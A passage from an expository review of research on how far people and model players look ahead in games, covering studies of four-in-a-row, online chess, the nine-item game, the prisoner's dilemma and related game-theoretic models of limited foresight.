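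Planning depth increased with experience. Thirty people played in five sessions, and their average depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in all. They also overlooked fewer features. Their playing strength improved by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to raise a player's expected score against a former equal from 50 to 63 per cent. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth rose by nearly a ply between their first 20 games and games 81 to 100.

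The players in the laboratory moved slightly faster in later sessions, so their added depth did not come from thinking longer. The researchers suggest that experienced players recognise important features more quickly and can judge more positions per second. If so, players with a fixed time budget could search deeper, but a fixed budget would not explain why they used less time. Under the value rules, deeper search is worthwhile when each ply takes less time, and the total time can rise or fall.

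In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated depth was about 0.6 of a ply greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but they did not play any better. They seem to have overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the extra depth. A modeller who changed only the depth to account for the extra time would have wrongly predicted better play.

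The estimates of four to six plies are probably too high for a player's concrete plans. The model's random errors accumulate along a line, so its later moves are only loosely planned. It also often keeps searching after settling on a move, because its stopping rule doesn't depend on what the search has found. To predict how long people take over each move, van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that ends the search when more cycles are unlikely to change the choice. The predicted times had an average correlation of 0.35 with people's times. With this rule the estimated depths are lower, though they still rise with expertise. Modellers cannot tell from the moves alone when people stop searching, so any estimate of depth in this game depends partly on the stopping rule they assume.

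### Thinking time in online chess

Chess players on a clock have to decide how to spread their thinking over a whole game. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, looked at two positions that had each occurred thousands of times on the website Lichess. To measure how much planning could help, they used the chess program Stockfish. They took the move it prefers after a search of depth 1, m₀, and the move it prefers after a search of depth 15, m₁. The benefit of planning is

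ΔU = U(m₁) − U(m₀),

where U is the estimated probability of winning after the move, according to the deeper search. In one position both searches favour the same move, so the benefit is zero. In the other, the deeper search finds a move that raises the probability of winning by about 0.15.

The data contain 12,384 moves from the first position and 12,786 from the second, in games that gave each player between one and 15 minutes, sometimes with extra seconds per move. Players with more time thought longer in both positions, but their thinking time rose much faster in the position where planning could help. Their moves in that position also got better with more time, up to a point, while the quality of their moves in the other position did not change.

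A fixed time budget explains why people think longer in slower games, but not why they spend most of the extra time on one position. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, earlier work led by Russek also found, in a large set of online games, that players think longer in positions where planning helps more, and that stronger players adjust more. But in the two repeated positions, weaker players responded most to a slower clock when planning could help. Strong players already found good moves in the fastest games and had less to gain from extra time.

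This evidence is also consistent with stopping rules other than the value of computation. A player who stops when searching another ply leaves the choice unchanged would also tend to stop early in the first position, because the shallow and deep searches agree there. A player who waits for a clear lead would do the same if the best move stands out. Stockfish also calculates the benefit of planning using the result of the deeper search, which players cannot know in advance. With only two positions, some other difference between them could account for part of the result, and thinking time is not the same as search depth.

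### Judging a game before playing it

People may plan much less when they are only judging a game. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) invented 121 variants of noughts and crosses and asked 484 people to judge them without playing an opponent. Some participants estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw, and others rated how much fun the game would be. They could try out moves on an empty board.

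The proposed model simulates 20 games between two players who look only one ply ahead. The players favour squares that extend their own rows, block the opponent's or lie near the centre. For example, building a row of three adds 2³ = 8 to a square's score, and blocking an opponent's row of three adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7, if three is not enough to win. The model stops each game after a random number of moves and counts it as a draw if nobody has won by then.

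This model predicted people's judgements of the outcomes well, which is evidence that people can form a reasonable view of a game from shallow, unfinished simulations. It doesn't show that they would look only one ply ahead when choosing a move, because trying to win requires finding a good move in a particular position, whereas people can judge whether a game is fair by averaging over careless play.

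### How far the evidence favours the value of computation

A fixed depth is the easiest rule to reject as a general account of how people plan. Depth in four-in-a-row changes with practice and time limits, the best fixed depth for the Tower of London changes with the instructions, and people in the maze plan more when more is at stake. A fixed depth can still be a useful summary of one person in one kind of position. A fixed budget can explain the effect of time limits, but not behaviour in the maze, where people's clicks changed with the size of the rewards even though the price per click stayed the same. The one-step value rule fails when the benefit of planning comes only after several steps.

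An aspiration level or a relative stopping rule can still fit how people plan if they adjust the threshold to the situation. Someone who always wanted a lead of 5 points would usually reach it sooner, and so click less, in a maze with rewards in the hundreds than in one with rewards of at most 6. Participants in the study by He and colleagues clicked more in the high-reward maze. They may have learnt a suitable threshold for their condition, and 35 rounds with immediate feedback gave them a good opportunity to do so.

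It is hard but possible to distinguish such a learnt threshold from the full value of computation. In Gabaix and Laibson's formula, when one option leads by 50, further thought is worth about 4 if it typically shifts the estimates by 50, and about 20 if it typically shifts them by 100. A player who weighs the value of computation would respond to this difference, which a fixed threshold ignores. The earlier maze experiments offer some evidence about which of the two people use. Simple rules fitted people's clicks much better once they took account of the spread of possible rewards as well as the average, but the full-value model still did better in six of the eight environments.

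That is reasonably good evidence that people respond to the value of planning in small problems they have practised. It is weaker evidence that they calculate that value, since people who had learnt from experience when to stop planning would behave in much the same way. People playing an unfamiliar game once, with little feedback, may stop quite differently.

None of these tasks tests the prediction that people plan less when chance matters more. A click in the maze revealed the exact reward, and the effect of a move in the puzzle and the board games never depended on chance. When chance can upset a plan, it may be better to take one step, see what happens and then plan again. A person could therefore look less far ahead each time without planning less overall.

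The direct comparisons between the value of computation and simpler rules also come entirely from tasks without an opponent. The four-in-a-row and chess studies did not include a full-value model. A person who finds a good route through a maze can safely stop planning and take it, but a good line of play in a game may fail if the opponent does not cooperate. With eight items left in the nine-item game, a player might notice that removing two leads to a win if the opponent also removes two, leaving four. A player who stopped planning there would lose to an opponent who removed one and left five. How much more planning the player needs depends on whether the opponent is likely to see that reply.

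## What players assume about each other's look-ahead

With eight items left in the nine-item game, a player who removes two is relying on the opponent not to leave five. This is reasonable against some opponents but hopeless against others, so a model of one player's look-ahead also needs an assumption about how far that player thinks the other can look ahead.

A player's assumption about the opponent's look-ahead matters only when the player hasn't found a forced win, whether or not one exists. A player who knows that removing three from eight items forces a win can ignore how far the opponent looks ahead. Suppose instead that both players look two plies ahead and value all unresolved positions equally. From eight items, removing three wins for certain, removing two wins two times in three, and removing one wins four times in nine. A random choice among these moves therefore wins about 70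 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent against an opponent who never errs.

Beliefs about the opponent also change how much thinking is worthwhile. In the earlier example with payoffs of 200 and 50, finding the right move against a perfect opponent gains 100, so a player who had looked two plies ahead would search the next two if each cost less than 50. Against the two-ply opponent, the right move gains only 44, and the limit falls to 22 per ply. A player may therefore stop early just because they think the opponent is weak.

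### Best responses to what the opponent can see

In Turrini's model, the player to move has a belief about every later position it can see. The belief covers how much of the game the player moving there will see, how that player will value it, and what that player believes about those who move later. To choose a move, the player:

1. takes a later position and the part of the game it thinks the mover there can see;
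2. uses this same procedure to work out what that mover expects to happen afterwards;
3. predicts the move that looks best to that mover, given those expectations;
4. repeats this for the other positions in view, then picks its own best move against the predicted replies.

The chain of beliefs has to end, because each one concerns a position further down the tree than the last.

In Turrini's three-player example, Ann's move depends on what she thinks Bob believes Charles can see. Ann can end the game with outcome g or pass to Bob, who can end it with f or pass to Charles, who chooses between d and e. Ann likes d best, then g, and ranks e and f equal last. She thinks Bob prefers e to f and f to d. She also thinks that Charles will notice only d, but that Bob expects Charles to notice only e. She therefore predicts that Bob will pass in the hope of e and that Charles will then choose d, so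 she passes. If she thought Bob shared her view of Charles, she would expect Bob to choose f, and she would take g instead.

Turrini proves that such a solution always exists. It matches the backward induction solution if every player sees the whole game, values it correctly and knows that the others do too. The time needed to compute it grows no faster than (n log n)², where n is the number of move sequences in the game. Nested beliefs therefore add little computational difficulty, although a game like chess still has far too many sequences for this to be practical.

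The model cannot represent a player who believes that an opponent sees lines of play the player does not, which limits its use for prediction. A chess novice facing a master, for example, knows that the master sees more, without knowing what. Level-k models have a similar gap, since each player in them believes that everyone else reasons less far. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed an experiment to look for behaviour outside those models, including that of people who think their opponent reasons further than they do.

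The other limitation is that Turrini takes the beliefs as given, without explaining where they come from or how an unexpected move should change them.

### Learning about the opponent during play

In Rampal's limited foresight equilibrium, each player has one of several levels of foresight and is uncertain about the opponent's level. Players choose moves using the part of the game they can see, and revise their beliefs about the opponent as the game goes on. Rampal proves that an equilibrium exists and shows that the model can account for experimental findings in bargaining and the centipede game. Philippe Jehiel's earlier equilibrium for players with limited horizons instead assumes that their forecasts are correct within those horizons.

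Suppose a player thinks an opponent is equally likely to look one ply ahead or to see the whole game, and the opponent faces eight items. If the opponent removes one or two, the player can be sure that it looks only one ply ahead. If it removes three, it has made the right move, but a one-ply player would do that by luck one time in three. The probability that it looks only one ply ahead therefore falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

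Moves therefore reveal information, which a far-sighted player may want to control. In Rampal's description of an earlier version of the model, players with high foresight consider their reputation. A strong player might make a weak move that looks harmless so that the opponent takes more risks later.

### Betting on the opponent's mistakes

Rampal added a choice to the nine-item game to test whether people respond to an opponent's foresight. Before play, each player chose whether to go first or second, and the computer carried out one player's choice, picked at random. Winning as first player paid 500 points, winning as second player paid 200, and losing paid 50, with 60 points worth a dollar.

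A player's choice matters only if the computer carries it out. In that case, choosing to go second secures 200 for anyone who knows the strategy, because the second player can always win. Going first wins only if the opponent errs. If p is the probability of an error, and the first player takes full advantage of it, going first pays

500p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 450p

on average. This exceeds 200 when p is greater than one third. The threshold assumes that the player cares only about the average payoff. Someone who dislikes risk would need a higher probability (about 46 per cent if they value a payoff by its square root).

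Rampal's model for this game has three types of player. The first looks one ply ahead and guesses when five or more items are left. The second plays perfectly once the order is settled, but can't see the second player's advantage when choosing whether to go first. It values each option by the midpoint of the best and worst payoffs, which is 275 for going first and 125 for going second, so it goes first. The third type sees the whole game and goes first only if it expects enough mistakes from its opponent. The one-ply type errs two times in three, so the third type must believe its opponent is at least 50 per cent likely to be that type. A player who goes first may therefore have missed the second player's advantage or may be betting on the opponent's mistakes, and the choice alone does not show which.

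Training some of the subjects helped separate these explanations. Of 154 subjects, 74 trained by playing 12 rounds among themselves, while the other 80 played an unrelated bargaining game. Everyone then played eight rounds together, and always knew whether their opponent had trained.

During training, the share of subjects choosing to go first fell from 78.4 to 2.7 per cent. Once the groups mixed, trained subjects chose to go first significantly more often against untrained opponents than against trained ones. In the first two mixed rounds, going first against untrained opponents earned them 216 points on average, compared with 194 for going second. An average of 216 implies that the opponent erred about 37 per cent of the time, just above the threshold. In later rounds going second earned more, and trained subjects increasingly chose it. Untrained subjects did not significantly adjust to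 their opponent's experience.

Generosity is an unlikely explanation. Trained subjects who went first had 15 chances to win after an opponent's mistake, and they took all 15.

The mistakes became much rarer near the end of the game. The table shows what percentage of moves from each winning position were wrong.

| Items left | Trained group, first four rounds of training | Untrained group, first four mixed rounds | All subjects, all rounds |
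|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.1 | 20.7 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 20.8 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Errors drop between six and four items, which is where a one-ply player in Rampal's model stops guessing. With four items left, such a player sees that leaving one guarantees a win. The smaller drop between seven and six suggests that some players saw one ply further. They could then rule out both wrong moves at six but only one of the two at seven. But those players should also err less at seven than at eight, and the subjects did not.

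Subjects also tended to remove just one item, a habit that foresight only partly explains. With nine items left, where every move loses against correct play, they removed one 41 per cent of the time, and two or three about 29 per cent each. Removing one is the best choice against an opponent with intermediate foresight, who finds eight items harder than seven or six. But subjects removed one even more often (53.5 per cent) with five items left, where it gains nothing against any foresight type in the model. Some may have wanted to delay the end of the game, so this habit is weak evidence that they were thinking about the opponent's look-ahead.

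### Judging an opponent from an earlier game

Rampal told subjects about their opponent's experience in the first experiment, but subjects in the second had to infer it. These 102 subjects, 48 of them trained, played with 13 items instead of nine. In each round, they first played a computer that never made mistakes, and they could choose who went first. Trained subjects then saw how their next human opponent had done against the computer, but not whether that opponent had trained.

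In the mixed rounds, trained subjects were significantly more likely to choose to go first against someone who had just lost to the computer. This choice benefited them on average, and they won 19 of the 22 games in which such an opponent's mistake gave them the chance. Pretending to be weak was not worthwhile, because a player who deliberately lost to the computer gave up 450 points, more than they could gain by misleading the next opponent.

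The limited foresight model explains the change by assuming that players update their beliefs about how far an opponent looks ahead. A one-ply player beats the computer only by choosing to go second and then guessing correctly twice, which happens one time in 18. Rampal estimated that 12 per cent of players were one-ply, 38 per cent saw everything except the second player's advantage, and 50 per cent saw the whole game. On these estimates, the chance that an opponent is one-ply falls to about 1 per cent if the opponent beat the computer and rises to about 37 per cent if the opponent lost.

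The threshold in this game is 37.5 per cent, because a one-ply player going second has an eight-in-nine chance of making at least one mistake. This puts the estimated belief after a loss almost exactly at the threshold. Rampal reports that the fitted model predicts going first in this case, but a slightly smaller share of one-ply players would reverse the prediction. The estimate shows that the model can match the behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about what people actually believed.

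### Comparing limited foresight with its rivals

Rampal compared limited foresight with level-k and agent quantal response models, using the first three mixed rounds of the first experiment and all the mixed rounds of the second. The table shows each fitted model's log likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed choices, with values closer to zero indicating a better fit.

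| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | −924.3 | −944.2 |
| Level-k without level-0 players | −947.1 | −1,111.9 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with level-0 players | −941.2 | −969.9 |
| Agent quantal response | −949.1 | −1,488.8 |

In the level-k model, a player at level 1 or above never makes a mistake from a winning position. Without an added error term, the model therefore gives zero probability to 13.4 per cent of the games in the first experiment and 57 per cent in the second. Adding level-0 players, who move at random, allows for mistakes but doesn't capture their pattern, because these players are no more accurate near the end of the game. In the quantal response model, players cannot update their view of an opponent who has just lost to the computer, which probably explains the model's poor fit in the second experiment.

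Limited foresight fits better in both comparisons, but less clearly than the table might suggest. In the first experiment, its advantage over quantal response is only marginally significant (a one-tailed p-value of 0.082), and quantal response fits better in games between two untrained players, where short look-ahead should be most common. In the second experiment, the fairest comparison is with the cognitive hierarchy with level-0 players, and the advantage of limited foresight over it has a p-value of 0.079.

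The winning model is also Rampal's own, and he chose the three foresight types and the midpoint rule. He did adjust the rival models in their favour, for example by letting level-k players change level after seeing the opponent's result. Independent tests on games he did not design would be more convincing. The evidence that people adjust to an opponent's skill is stronger, because it comes directly from their choices and does not depend on which model fits best.

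### Short-sighted or kind?

Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that people play the centipede game differently against a student than against a chess expert. According to Rampal, they concluded that people were responding to the opponent's rationality and not to altruism. Rampal objects that people may expect students to be more cooperative than chess experts, which would have the same effect.

The payoffs show why the two explanations are hard to separate. In the four-ply version described earlier, the first player gets 0.40 by taking at once, 0.20 if the opponent takes next, and at least 1.60 if the opponent passes. If q is the chance that the opponent passes, passing is better when

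1.60q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.40,

or when q is more than one in seven. The opponent might pass out of kindness or because it has not thought about the last move. The first player gains either way and has no need to know the reason.

In Rampal's games one player's win is the other's loss, so neither can gain from the other's cooperation. His results show that people exploit opponents who are weak at backward induction in such games, which makes Palacios-Huerta and Volij's explanation more plausible. But they do not show that the chess players were doing this, and at least one grandmaster in the later study by Levitt and colleagues passed because they trusted the other player.

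Rampal also points out that his trained subjects had recently made the same mistakes. They may have expected beginners to make mistakes because they remembered being beginners. A player who never found the game difficult, or who learnt it another way, might judge opponents less well.

### Unable to think further, or seeing no need to

A player may stop reasoning because further thought takes too much effort, or because the opponent seems unlikely to think any further. Alaoui and Penta (2016) separate these causes in a model of reasoning levels in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. A player reasons as if weighing the benefit of another step, which depends on the payoffs, against the effort it takes, which depends on the player's ability. This sets the player's own depth of reasoning. The player's behaviour depends on both that depth and what the player believes about the opponent's reasoning.

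In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, someone who can work through many levels of reasoning will still pick 33 if they think everyone else is choosing at random. Someone who can manage only one level also picks 33. Against a group of game theorists, the first person will pick a lower number, but the second may not be able to.

The same can happen with plies. Suppose each ply costs 30 in the eight-item position from the start of this section. A player who has looked two plies ahead stops there against the two-ply opponent, because the limit is 22, but searches two more against a perfect opponent, because the limit is 50. A modeller who estimated this player's depth from games against weak opponents would put it at two and underestimate the player against a strong one.

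The cost-benefit account doesn't require people to actually calculate costs and benefits. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (2022), Alaoui and Penta identify the conditions that a person's decisions to stop thinking must meet to be represented as a comparison of costs and benefits. Experimenters can therefore test the account by looking for people whose decisions don't meet those conditions.

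Several researchers have tried to tell whether people's reasoning is limited by their ability or by their beliefs about their opponents. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, distinguish how far a person can reason about an opponent from how far the person is willing to assume that the opponent is rational, so two people with the same ability may behave differently. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), in *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning*, write that recent experiments suggest beliefs often drive level-k behaviour, but that nobody yet fully understands how generally this is true. They propose using tutorials to separate the two causes. Rampal's training also helped separate them, because his trained subjects knew the winning strategy and still changed their choice depending on the opponent.

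Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, derive level-k behaviour from players who have no limit on their reasoning. Each player has a type k, which determines what the player believes about the opponent's type. In their version of the standard level-k model, a player of type 3 is certain of facing a type 2. Liu and Ziegler keep k separate from n, the number of steps of reasoning about rationality that the modeller assumes. The first step requires the player to be rational, the second requires the player to believe that the opponent is rational, and so on.

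If a player's depth of reasoning, n, is at least their level, k, the model makes the usual level-k predictions. If n is smaller, the model rules out only the choices that n rounds of eliminating bad options would remove. In the guessing game, a level-3 player picks 15 when n is 3. When n is 1, the same player could pick anything up to 67, because no higher number can be a best response. Liu and Ziegler argue that experimenters who summarise behaviour as a distribution of levels confuse k with n. If a person's measured level changes between two games, their beliefs about their opponents could have changed while their depth of reasoning stayed the same.

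They also show how much the usual predictions depend on the assumed behaviour of level 0. If the modeller knows only that players expect a lower-type opponent, and allows level 0 to behave in any way, the model excludes only choices that would be bad whatever the opponent did, even for players with a very high k. Their analysis covers games in which everyone moves at once, so it doesn't directly show how to separate beliefs from ability in look-ahead. But the two can be confused in look-ahead too, as the eight-item example shows.

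### Playing against a known short horizon

A player who knows exactly how an opponent looks ahead can plan accordingly. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) studies this in games such as poker, where players can't see everything that has happened. One player is fully rational and commits to a strategy for the whole game. The other looks k plies ahead, counting chance events as plies, and scores the positions there with a fixed function h. This limited player knows how the rational player will act within those k plies and picks the move with the best expected score. On its next turn it sees further into the game and may abandon its plan.

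How hard it is to find the best strategy against such an opponent depends on how far it looks ahead. An opponent that looks one ply ahead and faces no hidden information chooses the next position with the highest score. The rational player can't influence those scores, so it can list the opponent's possible moves in advance and plan against them. Kroer and Sandholm show that this takes time polynomial in the size of the game, provided the opponent breaks ties by a fixed rule or in the way that hurts the rational player most.

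An opponent who looks two plies ahead takes the rational player's next move into account, so the rational player can change what the opponent does by changing strategy. Finding the best strategy is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is also NP-hard at one ply if the game has hidden information. A short-sighted opponent may therefore be difficult to exploit fully in a large game, even with an accurate model of that opponent.

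Kroer and Sandholm measured how much a rational player could gain against a short-sighted opponent in two small poker games, with three and four cards. They gave the short-sighted player the expected value of each position in an equilibrium of the game, then added varying amounts of random error to those values. In the three-card game, a rational first player could exploit an opponent that looked one ply ahead, even when the values were exact. An opponent that looked two plies ahead with exact values did as well as a perfect player would. Larger errors made the opponent easier to exploit at either depth.

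In the four-card game, two plies were much better than one when the errors were small, but the second ply made almost no difference when the errors were large and also affected final results. Even exact values don't always protect a short-sighted player. In poker, an equilibrium often requires a player to mix two moves of equal value. A player who looks only at the values has no reason to mix them in the right proportions, and the opponent can take advantage.

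The method requires the rational player to know h. If it gets h wrong, the opponent may make moves it did not plan for, and Kroer and Sandholm warn that the rational player can then be exploited itself. They consider this less dangerous against opponents unlikely to look for such errors, such as passengers deciding whether to dodge a fare. Later work by Kroer, Farina and Sandholm handles uncertainty about h by planning for the worst case.

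In Rampal's nine-item game, a player who believes the opponent is one-ply can choose to go first instead of second. This choice gains 150 points on average if the belief is correct and loses 150 if the opponent is an expert. Going first makes sense only if the player is more likely to be right than wrong about the opponent.

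## How outcomes change when every player looks ahead a limited distance

A player usually benefits from looking further ahead than an opponent. But when every player looks further ahead, each faces opponents who also behave differently, so the outcome won't necessarily move steadily towards the one backward induction predicts.

Suppose both players in the nine-item game look equally far ahead, avoid any loss they can see and value all unresolved positions equally. The first player wins 46 per cent of games at one ply, 47 per cent at two, 33 per cent at three and none at four or more. In this game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Where players can also gain or lose together, an extra ply can make cooperation possible or end it.

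### Moves and countermoves in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they choose once and at the same time, they should both defect.

Researchers in conflict analysis, who study disputes such as those over shared rivers, instead suppose that the players are already in one of the game's four possible positions and ask whether either would leave it, given the countermoves that might follow. *Limited-move equilibria in 2 × 2 games* (Zagare, 1984) applies this approach to players who consider between one and four moves. *Classifying Limited-Move Stability Cycles in 2 × 2 Games* (Rêgo, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to any horizon of h moves, or h plies.

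Let G_h(i, s) be the position in which player i expects the dispute to end if it starts at s, i moves first and the players make at most h moves in turn. With no moves left, G₀(i, s) = s. Otherwise, let m be the position that i reaches by switching action, and j the other player. Then

G_h(i, s) = G_{h−1}(j, m) if i prefers that position to s, and s if not.

A position s is stable for player i if G_h(i, s) = s, and it is an equilibrium if it is stable for both players. The table applies this definition to player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, with outcomes ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

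| Starting position | Player 1 considers one ply | Player 1 considers two or more plies |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3) | defects, expecting 4 | stays at 3 |
| Only player 1 cooperates (1) | defects, expecting 2 | defects, expecting 2 |
| Only player 1 defects (4) | stays at 4 | stays at 4 |
| Both defect (2) | stays at 2 | stays at 2 |

Mutual cooperation is unstable at one ply, because defecting raises a player's result from 3 to 4. At two plies, each player sees that the other would respond by defecting too, leaving both with 2, so neither defects. The expected results at three plies are the same as at two. Since each horizon's results depend only on those for the horizon one ply shorter, they are also the same at every longer horizon.

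The second ply of look-ahead adds an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains stable at every horizon, so where the players end up depends on where they start. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same two stable outcomes for fully farsighted players who act independently. These results assume that players can see and answer each other's moves and care only about where the dispute ends. A player who could keep the gains from defecting before the other responded might still defect.

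In other games, looking further ahead never settles the outcome. In this example from Rêgo and colleagues, each cell gives player 1's ranking of the outcome and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses top | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Player 1 chooses bottom | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |

At one ply there is no equilibrium, because in every cell one of the players wants to switch. At two plies, top right becomes an equilibrium. Player 2 already has its best outcome there, and player 1 expects that switching to bottom right would make player 2 switch to bottom left, which is player 1's worst outcome. At three plies, player 1 sees that player 2 would not switch to bottom left, because player 1 could then switch to top left, which is player 2's worst outcome. Player 1 therefore leaves top right, which is no longer an equilibrium. There are two equilibria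 at every even number of plies and none at any odd number.

There are 78 distinct games in which two players each have two actions and strictly rank the four outcomes. Rêgo and colleagues found that in all of them, as the horizon grows, the predictions either settle or repeat every two or four plies. This pattern begins by the sixth ply, so a modeller needs to examine only a few horizons in games this small. Zagare found that 69 of the games have a stable outcome when players consider one or two moves, 57 when they consider three, and only 37 when the number of moves is unlimited. The number of moves doesn't affect which outcome is stable in 29 games, but in 15 others different outcomes are stable at different horizons, so an error about the horizon could lead to the wrong prediction.

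*Non-Cooperative Stability Definitions for Strategic Analysis of Generic Water Resources Conflicts* (Madani and Hipel, 2011) recommends that analysts who know little about the players try several definitions of stability and give more weight to outcomes that are stable under many of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this method slightly favours mutual defection. But players who were already cooperating and looked two plies ahead would have no reason to defect.

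### Correct forecasts over a short horizon

Limited-move stability counts only the final position. Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, studied games in which payoffs build up over time. Two players take turns to choose an action, each action stays in force until that player's next turn, and the game goes on for ever. Player i forecasts the nᵢ moves that follow its own, which is a depth of nᵢ + 1 plies. In a limited forecast equilibrium,

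- each player chooses the action with the highest average payoff over its horizon, according to its forecasts;
- the forecasts are correct for every action the player could take, including those it rejects.

Jehiel proved that such an equilibrium always exists if the number of actions is finite.

We can apply the definition to a prisoner's dilemma that pays 6 for defecting alone, 5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose a player expects each side to copy the other's last action from now on. The table shows that player's total payoff over the periods it can see.

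| Opponent's current action | Cooperate, two plies | Defect, two plies | Cooperate, three plies | Defect, three plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| Defecting | 0 + 5 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

At two plies, the best response is to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Each player therefore copies the other, as forecast, and players who start by cooperating keep cooperating. One-ply players always defect because they see the immediate gain but not the retaliation.

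This arrangement fails when players look three plies ahead. A player facing a defector then sees two periods of renewed cooperation, which outweigh the loss from being exploited once, so it forgives the defection. But if players always forgive, defecting has no penalty, so everybody defects. When both players look at least three plies ahead, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in this example. It is also an equilibrium at one and two plies, and cooperation is possible only at two.

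The depths that allow cooperation depend on the payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Without discounting, copying is an equilibrium for players who forecast n moves after their own if

T − R < n(R − P) < P − S.

The left-hand inequality ensures that retaliation lowers a defector's payoff enough to deter defection, and the right-hand one ensures that players are willing to retaliate. If being exploited lowered a player's payoff more, cooperation could survive when players look further ahead.

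Short foresight favours cooperation more in a later version of the model. Jehiel (2001), in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, again assumed that players forecast correctly up to a horizon, but let their assessment of what follows vary randomly with their state of mind. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players may then cooperate throughout but cannot defect throughout. Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, describes the result more strongly, saying that in every equilibrium players cooperate after the first few rounds.

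The two versions of Jehiel's model therefore disagree about whether permanent defection is possible, although players forecast correctly within their horizons in both.

*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) explains how players with limited foresight could learn to make perfect forecasts during a single long game. Each player considers a finite list of forecasting rules, acts on the most plausible one, and lowers a rule's plausibility when its forecast fails. Players also make occasional mistakes, which reveal how the opponent responds to actions they would not normally take. As mistakes become very rare, play almost surely ends up in a limited forecast equilibrium.

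This is more convincing for short horizons. If the opponent chooses between two actions at each move, there are only two possible forecasts of its next move, but 512 possible forecasts of its next nine moves, and players need a correct forecast for each action they could take. Jehiel's proof also concerns the very long run, and players in a short interaction may have little chance to learn.

### Why players with short foresight can survive

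Heller showed that a population of players need not become steadily more far-sighted, even if looking further ahead helps an individual and takes no extra resources. In his model, players meet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, and more successful types become more common. A player with a foresight of k steps realises that the game is about to end when k rounds remain. Each step is a round in which both players act at once, not a ply. Before the game, each player has a probability p of learning the opponent's foresight.

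Each player gets A per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets A + 1, and the other gets 0. In the population that Heller found to be stable, some players look one step ahead and the rest look three steps ahead. They all cooperate while the end is too far ahead for them to foresee. One-step players defect in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they know that their opponent also looks three steps ahead.

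When A = 5, p = 0.5 and foresight has no cost, half the population is of each type. The table shows each type's average earnings over the last three rounds.

| Player | Against one step | Against three steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Three steps | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |

Three-step players gain a point against one-step players by defecting one round before them. But one-step players do better against three-step players than other three-step players do. An opponent that recognises a one-step player cooperates for an extra round because it knows the player will not defect early, whereas three-step players that recognise each other defect sooner. Each type does worse as it becomes more common, so neither can displace the other.

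In general, the share of three-step players is (1 − c)/(p(A − 1)), where c is the payoff a player loses by having three steps of foresight instead of one. With A = 5 and c = 0, the share falls from 62.5 to 36 per cent as p rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Having little foresight is a greater advantage when players can more easily recognise each other's foresight.

This balance requires c < 1/A, a game that is likely to be long, and

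A(1 − c)/(A − 1)² < p < (A − 1)/A.

In the example, p must lie between about 0.31 and 0.8. If p is too low, opponents rarely recognise a one-step player, so short foresight brings too little benefit. If p is too high, players recognise each other so often that they compete to defect ever earlier. Within the range, a player that looks more than three steps ahead gains nothing from the extra foresight. Even when it recognises a three-step opponent, it does best to wait until three rounds remain before defecting, because the opponent may not have recognised it.

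Heller proved that when A is greater than 3 and the penalty for extra foresight is small, this is the only stable population in which players cooperate while the end is far away. Other stable populations exist, including one in which everyone looks one step ahead and always defects. In long games, though, a small group of cooperators can invade that population. If A = 5 and the chance of another round is 99 per cent, they can do so once they make up 0.25 per cent of it.

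The model is theoretical, but it is roughly consistent with a ten-round experiment by Selten and Stoecker, which Heller cites. Pairs usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four. This supports short foresight in general, but not the specific mixture of one and three steps. The model's result also depends on a game in which looking ahead reduces the players' combined earnings. In the nine-item game, a player known to be short-sighted would be easier to beat.

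### Limited foresight in networks

When people form a network, such as a set of business partnerships, one new link can lead other people to add or cut links. The standard test of whether a network is stable, pairwise stability, ignores these reactions. A network passes if nobody would gain immediately by cutting a link and no two people would gain immediately by adding one. At the other extreme, farsighted stability assumes that people foresee the whole chain of reactions.

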